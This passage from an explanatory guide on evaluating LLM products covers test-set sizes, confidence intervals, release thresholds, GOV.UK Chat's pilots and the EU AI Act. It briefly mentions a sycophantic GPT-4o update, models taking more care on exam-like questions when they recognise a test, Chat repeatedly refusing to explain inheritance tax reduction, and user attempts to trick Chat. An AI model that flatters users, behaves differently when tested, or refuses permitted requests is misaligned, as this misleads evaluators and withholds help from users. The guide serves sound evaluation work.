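
The department can check the coverage of its synthetic cases in a similar way. It could collect 100 questions from people who try the chatbot before launch and, for each one, have an adviser look for a synthetic case that raises the same difficulty. If 30 questions have no match, basing new cases on those 30 would improve coverage more than adding another thousand variations on the existing cases.

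## How many test cases are enough?

The number depends on what the team wants to find out. Thirty cases can expose a common fault, but measuring accuracy closely takes hundreds, and ruling out a very rare failure takes tens of thousands. These are typical requirements for a product that is right about 90% of the time:

| What the team wants to learn | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, to within 2.6 percentage points | 500 |
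| Whether accuracy is 80% for one group and 90% for another | 200 in each group |
| Whether a new version is three points better | About 780, with both versions answering all of them |
| That a serious failure affects fewer than 1 answer in 100 | 300, with no failures |
| That it affects fewer than 1 answer in 10,000 | 30,000, with no failures |

### The margin around an overall score

Suppose the department tests its benefits chatbot on 500 questions and 450 of the answers are right. Another 500 questions would probably give a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin of error is:

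margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In this formula, p is the share of right answers and n is the number of cases. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a test score and the true rate. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin on either side of the score that would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. For the chatbot, the margin is 2.6 points, so the true rate probably lies between 87% and 93%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so 2,000 questions would bring it to 1.3 points.

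The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for errors in the verified answers or for test questions unlike those users ask. Correcting for a grader's mistakes widens the margin.

This formula is standard in opinion polling, but people testing language models seldom used it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained how to apply it and related methods to these tests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions and recommends publishing a standard error with every score.

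The US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test set, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The estimate of generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because it also depends on which questions happened to be in the set. One system can therefore be reliably better than another on a fixed set without good evidence that it is better in general. The department needs generalized accuracy because claimants will ask their own questions.

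### Why small sets need a different formula

The simple formula works badly when the test set is small or nearly every answer is right. If the chatbot gets 29 of 30 questions right, the formula gives a range of 90% to 103%. If it gets all 30 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the chatbot never makes mistakes.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on this formula for sets of fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 cases, ranges that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is:

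centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The first line moves the centre of the range from the observed score towards 50%, and moves it further when there are fewer cases. The two methods give similar results once the set is large.

| Right answers | Simple formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
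| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 450 of 500 | 87.4% to 92.6% | 87.1% to 92.3% |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 88.7% to 91.3% | 88.6% to 91.2% |

Advice conflicts on another popular method, the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the team's results and measures how much the score varies. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes it as a common way to calculate intervals. But Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated sets of 15 to 100 cases and strongly advises against using it with fewer than 100, because most versions gave intervals that were too narrow. For example, if all 30 answers are right, every new sample also has a perfect score, and the margin is again zero.

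### Finding a gap between groups

Suppose 40 of the 500 questions are in Welsh and the chatbot answers 33 of them correctly. That is 82.5%, well below the overall 90%, but the Wilson interval runs from 68% to 91%, so the chatbot could be much worse in Welsh or just as good. If its true accuracy in Welsh were 90%, it would still get seven or more of the 40 wrong about one time in ten.

To avoid such an unclear result, the team can calculate in advance how many cases it needs:

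cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates the team wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the test's power). To tell 80% accuracy from 90%, the team needs 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 cases per group. Telling 85% from 90% takes about 680 per group.

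With 40 Welsh questions and 460 others, the department would miss a true gap between 80% and 90% about two times in three. About 150 Welsh questions would be enough, rather than 200, because it already has so many others.

An unclear result is not evidence of equal performance. The department should report the range for Welsh and collect more questions, especially if a score of 68% would be unacceptable.

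### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the previous version of the chatbot got 435 of the same 500 questions right, or 87%. The new version correctly answers 30 of the questions the previous version got wrong, but misses 15 that it got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 420 | 15 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 35 |

A paired test uses only the 45 cases where the results differ:

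z = (fixed − broken) ÷ √(fixed + broken) = 15 ÷ √45 ≈ 2.2

If the two versions were equally good, a difference large enough to give a z above 1.96 would occur, in one direction or the other, less than 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. If the team instead treats the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, it divides the three-point difference by a standard error of about two points. The resulting z of about 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

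The paired test is more sensitive because both versions answer the same questions. If each version answered a separate set, one might score better only because its questions were easier. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra cases.

For small sets of right-or-wrong results, Arawjo recommends the McNemar mid-p test, which calculates the probability from the same two counts without the normal approximation. In this example, it gives a probability of about 2.6% for a split at least this uneven if neither version is better.

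The size of the improvement matters too. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the gain could be large or barely noticeable. The healthcare primer recommends reporting such intervals because even a tiny difference can be statistically significant in a large sample. It also advises choosing the sample size in advance, based on the smallest difference that would matter.

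If three points is the smallest difference that matters to the department and about 9% of results change between versions, the department needs roughly 780 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 500 cases, it would detect a true three-point improvement only about 60% of the time. If it tested each version on separate questions, it would need about 1,770 per version. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, using different assumptions about how much the scores vary.

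### Ruling out rare failures

None of the 50 wrong answers in the test told a disabled person not to apply for a benefit they could get, but that mistake may be too rare to have appeared. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% failure rate and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

If a product passes all 300 test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the upper limit at 3 ÷ n when none of n cases fail. A single failure in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%.

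Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA's *Starter Kit* puts the number at roughly 10,000, which gives only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Few teams can check that many answers, but they can concentrate on the cases where a failure is possible. If this mistake can affect only disabled claimants, and their questions make up a tenth of the total, 300 test cases from that group without the mistake put the upper limit on its rate at about 0.1% of all questions. Deliberate attacks can find rare failures even faster, but the share of attacks that succeed doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter the failure.

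### Running each case more than once

If a product has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, it has only a 59% chance of answering correctly five times in a row (0.9⁵). A product can also average 90% on a 500-question test by always getting the same 450 questions right and the other 50 wrong. Testers can't tell these two patterns apart from a single run.

| After five runs of 500 questions | Each question right 90% of the time | 450 always right, 50 always wrong |
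|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Questions right all five times | 59% | 90% |
| Margin of error | 1.2 points | 2.6 points |

In the first case, the team needs to make the chatbot more consistent. In the second, the team can look for what the 50 questions have in common, such as a missing page of guidance.

Real products fall between these extremes. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about a simple table of data, the models' results were fairly consistent across repeated attempts at the same question but varied more from one question to another. On questions about whether an argument was logically valid, the results varied more between attempts at the same question than from one question to another.

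Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that reliability should be a separate objective of testing. The comment responds to NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Repeated runs improve precision only up to a point. Five runs of 500 questions are not 2,500 independent cases, because they still cover only 500 situations. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, has two parts:

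variance = (variation between questions + variation between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

Running each question more than once reduces only the variance that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Compared with a single run, two runs per question cut the total variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

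*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from a group of governments, advises evaluators to weigh statistical power against cost when choosing the number of cases and runs. By the formula above, adding a new case reduces the margin at least as much as running an old one again. But an expert must write and check the answer to a new case, while another run may cost a few pence, so teams with few cases should usually run each one more than once.

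A team should test its product at the same temperature users will get. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance goes into a model's answers. Lowering it reduces variation, but Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the lower setting, because it changes the model's behaviour.

IMDA suggests that teams with little money repeat only a targeted subset of tests, such as prompts that gave borderline unsafe answers. This shows whether those answers are stable, but mixing the new results into the overall score would inflate it. If each of 500 questions has a 90% chance of success, about 50 will fail. Rerunning those 50 and counting the new passes would raise the score from about 90% to about 99% with no change to the product.

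### Related questions count for less

Teams often enlarge a set by rewording the questions they have. Suppose the department's 500 cases are really 100 questions, each worded in five ways. If the chatbot has the wrong rule for one question, it will probably fail all five versions. The design effect measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each family of related questions, and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results are. ρ is 0 if the results within a family are unrelated and 1 if the whole family always passes or fails together. With five cases per family and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 500 cases then give only as much information as about 167 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.6 to 4.6 points.

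Adding five more wordings of every question would double the work but reduce the margin only to 4.4 points. Adding 100 new questions with five wordings each would reduce it to 3.2 points.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on maths problems made by changing the details in templates. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 points between sets of 100 problems when each set came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when each came from ten. The effect was much weaker for programming tasks from the same software project, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

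Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how results move together within families. On one set of reading questions, it was three times as large as the simple standard error. But this method needs a reasonable number of families, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it gave poor intervals on small sets. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier tests and uses it to widen the margin. A product team can do this with results from previous versions, though ρ may differ for a new version.

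A large set of test cases can include many related ones. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* reports using 2,800 questions to test Singapore Airlines' search assistant. About a third were the airline's own test questions altered with synonyms or misspellings. These added less information about the assistant's overall accuracy than the same number of new questions would have. Resaro lists running each question several times as a possible future improvement.

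### Weighting an unbalanced set back to real use

When a test set has a larger share of edge cases than real use, as ThemeBuilder's did, the raw score understates how often users will get a right answer. The team can correct this by multiplying the score for each group of cases by that group's expected share of real questions, then adding the results.

| Type of question | Test cases | Right | Share of real use | Contribution |
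|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 300 | 290 (96.7%) | 80% | 77.3 |
| Complicated | 120 | 100 (83.3%) | 15% | 12.5 |
| Edge case | 80 | 60 (75.0%) | 5% | 3.8 |
| All | 500 | 450 (90.0%) | 100% | 93.6 |

The weighted score is 93.6% instead of 90%, with a margin of 2.0 points. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of a sum, in which each group contributes its squared share of real use multiplied by its p(1 − p) ÷ n. The margin would be much wider if the set contained only a few routine questions, because most of the score would depend on those few.

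Before launch, the shares are estimates, perhaps from telephone records, so the department should recalculate the score with other plausible values. If edge cases made up 15% of real use and routine questions 70%, the weighted score would fall to 91.4%. Qiu found a similar distortion in the programming tasks. Giving small and large software projects an equal chance of selection lowered the average score by three to four points, and weighting by difficulty removed most of the error.

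### False alarms when a team checks many groups

If the department checks 20 groups, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With enough groups, at least one will nearly always seem to do badly by chance.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of checks. A group's gap then counts as statistically significant only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, is below 0.25%. This limits the overall risk of a false alarm to 5%, but makes real problems harder to detect. The team would need about 370 cases per group instead of 200 to tell 80% from 90%.

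The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and is designed to limit the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. The team lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75%, and so on. It then flags the group with the last p-value at or below its limit, and every group before it. If the smallest values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 3%, and the rest are above 5%, the method flags three groups, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

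The team should decide which groups to include before it sees the results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method to a stated list of main tests and labels the others exploratory. The team can do the same, then write new cases for any exploratory group with worrying results. Missing a real gap may do far more harm than testing a group again, so a result that is not significant after a strict correction can still be worth following up.

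### What a set of 30 cases can show

Many teams work with far fewer cases than these calculations require. Most testers in the Singapore pilot ran a few hundred. As good practice, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for sets smaller than 15.

| What the team wants to know | What 30 independent cases can show |
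|---|---|
| Is the product failing badly? | Usually clear: 15 right answers give an interval of 33% to 67% |
| Does it have a fault that affects 1 answer in 10? | A 96% chance of seeing it at least once |
| Does it have a fault that affects 1 answer in 100? | A 26% chance of seeing it |
| Is it right at least 95% of the time? | Not shown even by a perfect score, which has a lower limit of 89% |
| Is a new version better? | Only if the improvement is large, such as five cases fixed and none broken |

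Thirty cases are useful early in development, when faults are common and someone can read every answer, but they are poor evidence that a product is good enough. A product that is right only 80% of the time would still score 90% or more on thirty cases about one time in eight. A team would need at least 73 cases, all answered correctly, to support a claim of 95% accuracy using the Wilson interval.

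Small test sets are especially misleading when a team uses them to choose among many versions. Arawjo describes a developer who uses 30 cases to pick the best of 40 combinations of eight models and five prompts. If every combination is right 90% of the time and they fail independently, there is an 82% chance that at least one will get a perfect score, although none is better than the others. The developer can check the apparent winner on held-out cases.

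## How do teams decide that a product is ready for release?

So far the benefits chatbot has had a single release threshold of 95% accuracy. In practice a release decision needs several rules, because one score can't show whether the chatbot fails a particular group, makes a dangerous mistake or does worse than the service people already have. The department might write its rules like this:

| Rule | Requirement | Result | Outcome |
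|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | At least 95% | 96% | Pass |
| Accuracy in each language | At least 90% | English 97%, Welsh 84% | Fail |
| Blocking failure | No answer tells an eligible person not to apply | None in 1,000 cases | Pass |
| Regressions | At most 1% of the cases the last version got right | 0.6% | Pass |
| Current service | At least as many good decisions as people make with the web pages | 81% against 74% | Pass |

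A department that looked only at the average would release this version, but one that set separate minimums would have to improve the Welsh answers first or launch in English only.

Separate minimums also make a good product more likely to fail by chance. Suppose a product is right 92% of the time in each of ten groups, the minimum is 90%, and the team tests 200 cases per group. Each group has about a 12% chance of scoring below 90%, so there is about a 73% chance that at least one will. The team should decide in advance how to treat results near the minimum. Where mistakes do serious harm, it can require the whole margin of error to be above the minimum. A score of 92% on 200 cases would then fail, because the true rate could be as low as 87%. Where mistakes matter less, the team can respond to a narrow miss by testing more cases.

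### Failures that block release whatever the score

IMDA recommends "hard-gates" for failures that could cause severe or irreversible harm, such as dangerous answers about self-harm, and for content that breaks the law. To clear a hard-gate, the product must pass every case in the test set. If it fails one, the team fixes the cause and tests again. A pass covers only the known cases in the set, so the product may still fail on others.

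Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines an overall threshold with a gate for certain individual failures. It has 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers, and by default it requires 95% of a chatbot's answers to be safe. IMDA defends this figure by arguing that most users are harmless and no product can resist every inventive attack. But a chatbot could meet the threshold with 80 unsafe answers, and one of them might mislead someone about a medicine. A single failure of that kind therefore calls for investigation and a fix, whatever the overall score.

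A release gate also needs a minimum number of test cases. A small set can easily miss a rare failure, so without a minimum, teams that test less are more likely to pass.

### Comparing with the last version and the current service

An update can raise average accuracy and still break answers that were correct. If it fixes 60 of 1,000 cases and breaks 40, accuracy rises by two points, but users with those 40 questions are worse off. A team might accept no regressions on questions where a mistake is serious and a small number elsewhere. It should rerun a failed case before counting it as a regression, because a question that both versions get right 90% of the time will pass on the old version and fail on the new one about 9% of the time.

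IMDA suggests that a new version should be at least as safe as the previous one, and a product at least as safe as the model it is built on. Where no absolute threshold is obvious, it also suggests comparing the product with similar products or with the people who did the work before.

The most useful comparison for the benefits chatbot is with what claimants would do without it. Suppose telephone advisers are right 95% of the time, but 40% of callers give up before they get through. Out of 100 callers, 57 get a right answer, three get a wrong one and 40 get none. A chatbot that answers everyone and is right 85% of the time gives 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If giving up scores zero, the same as a declined question on the earlier scale, the chatbot is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

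### Why set thresholds before seeing the results?

IMDA advises setting thresholds before testing because this makes people discuss which failures they would accept and keeps them from choosing a threshold to fit the result. A team that has worked on a product for a year and then sees a score of 92% can easily persuade itself that 90% was always enough. For a new kind of product, IMDA suggests running a small sample first to learn what scores are realistic. The team should then leave those cases out of the release test.

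Fixed thresholds can still lead to bad decisions. IMDA warns that a product may pass with 99% accuracy even though the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. Errors in the verified answers can also make a good product fail. Thresholds cover only what the team thought to measure, as OpenAI found when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update. IMDA therefore lets teams raise or lower a threshold after testing if they have evidence for the change and document it.

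It makes sense to allow more freedom to stop a launch than to approve one. Launching a product that misses a threshold exposes users to a risk that the organisation had already decided was too high, so waiving the threshold should require a written reason and the agreement of someone outside the development team.

The UK framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, also separates the recommendation from the decision. Testers report results for each quality, count the faults by severity, and recommend release, release with conditions, or more work. The people accountable for the service then decide. They must explicitly accept any ethical or safety problem they can't fix, and they should give a reason when they sign off any remaining gap between groups.

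### GOV.UK Chat's first trial

GOV.UK Chat is a real chatbot much like the imaginary benefits chatbot. It answers questions using guidance published on GOV.UK, the UK government's website. The Government Digital Service, which developed it, has published an unusual amount about how it was tested.

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes a trial in five phases, with a decision after each about what to do next. The service built the first prototype in July 2023. The first three phases were internal and included red-teaming by colleagues across government. About a dozen users took part in the fourth phase, and the team invited 1,000 to the fifth.

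Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But experts who checked a sample of answers found that accuracy fell short of what GOV.UK requires. The product also gave a few invented answers, mostly to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The team kept developing the product instead of opening it to everyone.

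### Six criteria for improvement

After early testing, the team defined six criteria, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Answers stick to the GOV.UK pages that the search step found |
| Relevance and answer rate | Answers address the question, and the product handles out-of-scope questions properly |
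| Factual accuracy | GOV.UK sources support every fact |
| Factual completeness | Answers include all the necessary details |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
| Reputational safety | Answers are unlikely to be inappropriate or embarrassing |

Each new version was meant to improve at least one of these metrics without making any of the others worse. Individual answers can still get worse while the metrics hold steady.

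The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the product's official transparency record from October 2025, describes test sets of user questions, each with an "ideal answer", and other questions labelled with how the product should handle them. Neither kind is public. Model graders scored answers for relevance, groundedness, and factual precision and recall. Human reviewers separately judged accuracy, completeness and the quality of the interaction. The team's software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, tests components one at a time by comparing their actual output with the expected output.

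Reviewing conversations and failures led the team to add a step that identifies the type of request, and a check on each answer before the user sees it. Because Chat covers a wide range of guidance, the team also ruled out fixes aimed at individual questions. That rule helps prevent a product from passing its test set without improving on other questions.

### Two public pilots

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots, one on the GOV.UK website and one in its app. A minister's answer in the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates the app pilot to October 2025.

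| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs and 419 conversations | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| User research | 99 remote tests with five timed tasks each; 15 people kept diaries for a week | 12 people observed; 144 gave feedback on different answer speeds and formats |
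| Survey replies analysed | 576 | 45 |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics in the latest. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question. The Government Digital Service credits its data scientists and better underlying models for the improvement. The prototype used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and later versions used Anthropic's Claude models.

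On the website, Chat had sometimes failed to answer because of how people phrased their questions, so the team had it ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy applies only to the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none.

Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users found this acceptable, but satisfaction rose when the researchers simulated faster answers. The team chose the model that gave the most accurate answers within a tolerable time. Showing each answer as the model writes it would make the wait feel shorter, but the team would first have to redesign some of its safeguards.

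Users made 508 attempts to trick Chat into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and the safeguards stopped them all. This is reassuring, although the count may not include attempts that nobody recognised.

In the app pilot's survey, 73% of users found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied, close to the 2023 figures despite the large rise in accuracy. The survey had only 45 replies, so the true share who found Chat useful could be from about 59% to 84%. The surveys therefore can't show whether users noticed the improvement.

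### The launch

On 16 March 2026, the service announced that the findings had given it the confidence to open Chat to all users of the app. It reported the 90% as a result but did not say what score would have stopped the launch.

The Government Digital Service released Chat in two stages, according to its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). It added Chat to the app on 26 March without publicity, so that the team could watch how people used it and check its safeguards. More than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the following weeks. The service reported that Chat performed at the same level as in the recent pilot, but gave no performance figures, and officially launched it on 14 May.

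The government also limited what it released. Chat is available only in the app, doesn't give advice and doesn't translate its answers. The consumer organisation Which? reports that the government left out translation because it couldn't yet guarantee accurate translations. Telephone helplines remain open, according to the launch announcement, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* (2026).

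### Outside tests of its tax answers

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested Chat in May 2026 with common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers:

| Question | Chat's answer | LITRG's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone with £5,000 in bank interest need to do a tax return? | Explained that the savings threshold is £10,000 but other factors might apply | Comprehensive and useful |
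| Is capital gains tax due on a house given to a sister? | No tax would arise | Wrong, because tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value |
| Does someone with a £33,000 pension have to repay their winter fuel payment? | "No", followed by a suggestion to check the income threshold | Potentially misleading, because other income could take the person over £35,000 |

LITRG's results suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but it cautioned that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax. LITRG published neither the number of questions nor a score. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports the same tests, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds that Chat's sources exclude the detailed manuals of HMRC, the UK tax authority, so some tax questions may be harder to answer fully.

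Which? tried a handful of its readers' questions on three subjects. Chat gave a detailed answer about new rules on digital tax records. What it said about rental income was correct, but it left out that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It repeatedly refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the writer reworded the question. A refusal like this could lower the answer rate without affecting the accuracy score.

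These tests can't establish how accurate Chat is on tax. Even if it were right 90% of the time, ten questions would produce at least one wrong answer about two times in three. The tests are better evidence of how it fails. The winter fuel answer is a useful test case because someone who reads only the first word would miss the necessary warning that follows. Which? notes that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty.

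### How 90% overall can hide a weak topic

LITRG's impression of tax could be right even if the government's overall figure is too. This invented example shows how:

| Topic | Share of test questions | Accuracy | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 25% | 75% | 18.75 |
| Everything else | 75% | 95% | 71.25 |
| All topics | 100% | | 90% |

Suppose a product answers 90% of all test questions accurately, and 95% of those on subjects other than tax. If tax made up 10% of the test, accuracy on tax would be only 45%. The mix of questions also affects how well the total reflects real use. If tax made up 25% of the test but 40% of users' questions, users would get accurate answers 87% of the time. Tax is one of the three subjects with the strongest demand since the soft launch, along with benefits and with driving and transport.

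Publishing results for each of the main topics would resolve much of this. If the 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot were spread evenly over ten topics, each result would have a margin of error of about five points, which is small enough to reveal a large weakness on tax questions.

### What the published figures leave out

The government's reports on the pilots also don't break down results by age, disability, ethnicity, first language or any other demographic characteristic, so readers can't tell from them whether Chat works as well for someone who struggles with written English as for a confident writer. The app pilot used Apple's test system, so Android users took no part. The app needs a fairly recent phone, and Computer Weekly reports that its accessibility statement lists some limitations.

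The error rate also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. A missing detail and a false statement that costs someone thousands of pounds each count as one inaccurate answer. A reader who knows only that 10% of answers were inaccurate can't tell how many could cause serious harm.

Comparisons with the alternatives are also incomplete. The first experiment did not compare Chat with search because the existing metrics weren't suitable. The Government Digital Service says later research found Chat faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK alone, and comparable to using the site's search function. It also says Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used AI assistants, but its report on the pilots doesn't name them or give their scores. The Open Data Institute (ODI) is releasing a benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, that could help outsiders make such comparisons, and it plans to add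 Welsh.

A product that gives direct answers may need to be more accurate than a search engine. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* argues that a clear, personalised answer leads people to assume that someone has already interpreted the rules for them. The first trial's finding about trust in the GOV.UK name supports this concern and is a reason to hold an official chatbot to a higher standard than a general-purpose one.

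### What the EU AI Act requires

No general law sets a pass mark for every generative AI product. The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the release decision, but its main testing duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A chatbot that only explains benefits rules would probably fall outside this category, but a system that assesses people's eligibility for benefits on behalf of a public authority could fall within it.

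The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers must therefore choose their metrics and acceptable failure rates in advance, but the article doesn't specify any figures. It also allows testing in real-world conditions.

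Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the people and the setting in which the system will be used. Under Article 15, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

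| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world that put a system on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. For example, the Taiwanese company behind MIND Interview would probably have to meet the testing duties if it sold its hiring tool in the EU.

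The European Union's 2026 law also makes it easier to test for bias. Providers of high-risk AI systems already had a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The law extends that basis to other AI systems, but only in exceptional cases where using the data is strictly necessary, and with strict safeguards.

The same law sets an earlier date, 2 December 2026, for a ban that isn't limited to high-risk systems. Providers may not release a system in the EU if it is intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or if it foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. According to the law's preamble, safeguards should "demonstrably" prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A team building an image generator therefore needs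 evidence that its safeguards work, and legal advice on how to collect it, because producing some of this material can be a crime even in a test.

### Guidance that teams can choose to follow

The other main documents are advisory.

| Document | Status | Advice on release |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's *Starter Kit* | Voluntary | Set thresholds for each risk before testing, then examine failures as well as scores |
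| UK cross-government framework | Advice for public bodies | Document targets early, test in proportion to the risk, and record who approved the release |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Show that the system works in conditions like those of its intended use, then decide whether to proceed |

IMDA lets each organisation choose its own threshold because a medical product needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. It advises breaking down accuracy by topic, and breaking down the results of tests for biased decisions by characteristics such as age, gender and race. For GOV.UK Chat, a breakdown by topic would mean reporting accuracy on tax questions separately.

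Departments can adapt the UK framework, which describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard". For example, they can choose their own test for differences between groups. But they must still comply with the binding laws it refers to, including the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination, and the accessibility regulations for public bodies.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and its 2024 profile for generative AI don't set a score that a product must reach. NIST's more recent draft on automated benchmarks covers how to design and report tests, so a US team that follows all three documents still has to choose its own release threshold. Particular uses may also be subject to separate laws, such as New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools.

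## How well do test results predict what happens after release?

Anyone who launches the benefits chatbot because it scored 96% is predicting that claimants will get right answers about 96% of the time. Researchers call how well a test predicts such outcomes its predictive validity. The outside checks on GOV.UK Chat raised doubts about its 90% score but covered too few questions to settle them. Even a large test can mislead, for at least four reasons.

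| Reason | How it might affect the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative inputs | The test has few questions about overpayments, but many claimants ask about them |
| Changed behaviour | Claimants who come to trust the chatbot start pasting in whole letters and asking what to do |
| Differences between the test and live systems | The live search step finds old pages that the test copy doesn't contain |
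| Test recognition | The model takes more care over tidy, exam-like questions than over rambling messages |

Errors in a test can cancel out. A test set full of hard questions makes the product look worse than it is, while a model that behaves more cautiously when tested makes it look better. A single test score that matches live performance is therefore weak evidence that the test works.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

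OpenAI has published an unusually thorough check of its own predictions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method called Deployment Simulation, which the company announced in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
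2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader's instructions for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After launch, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

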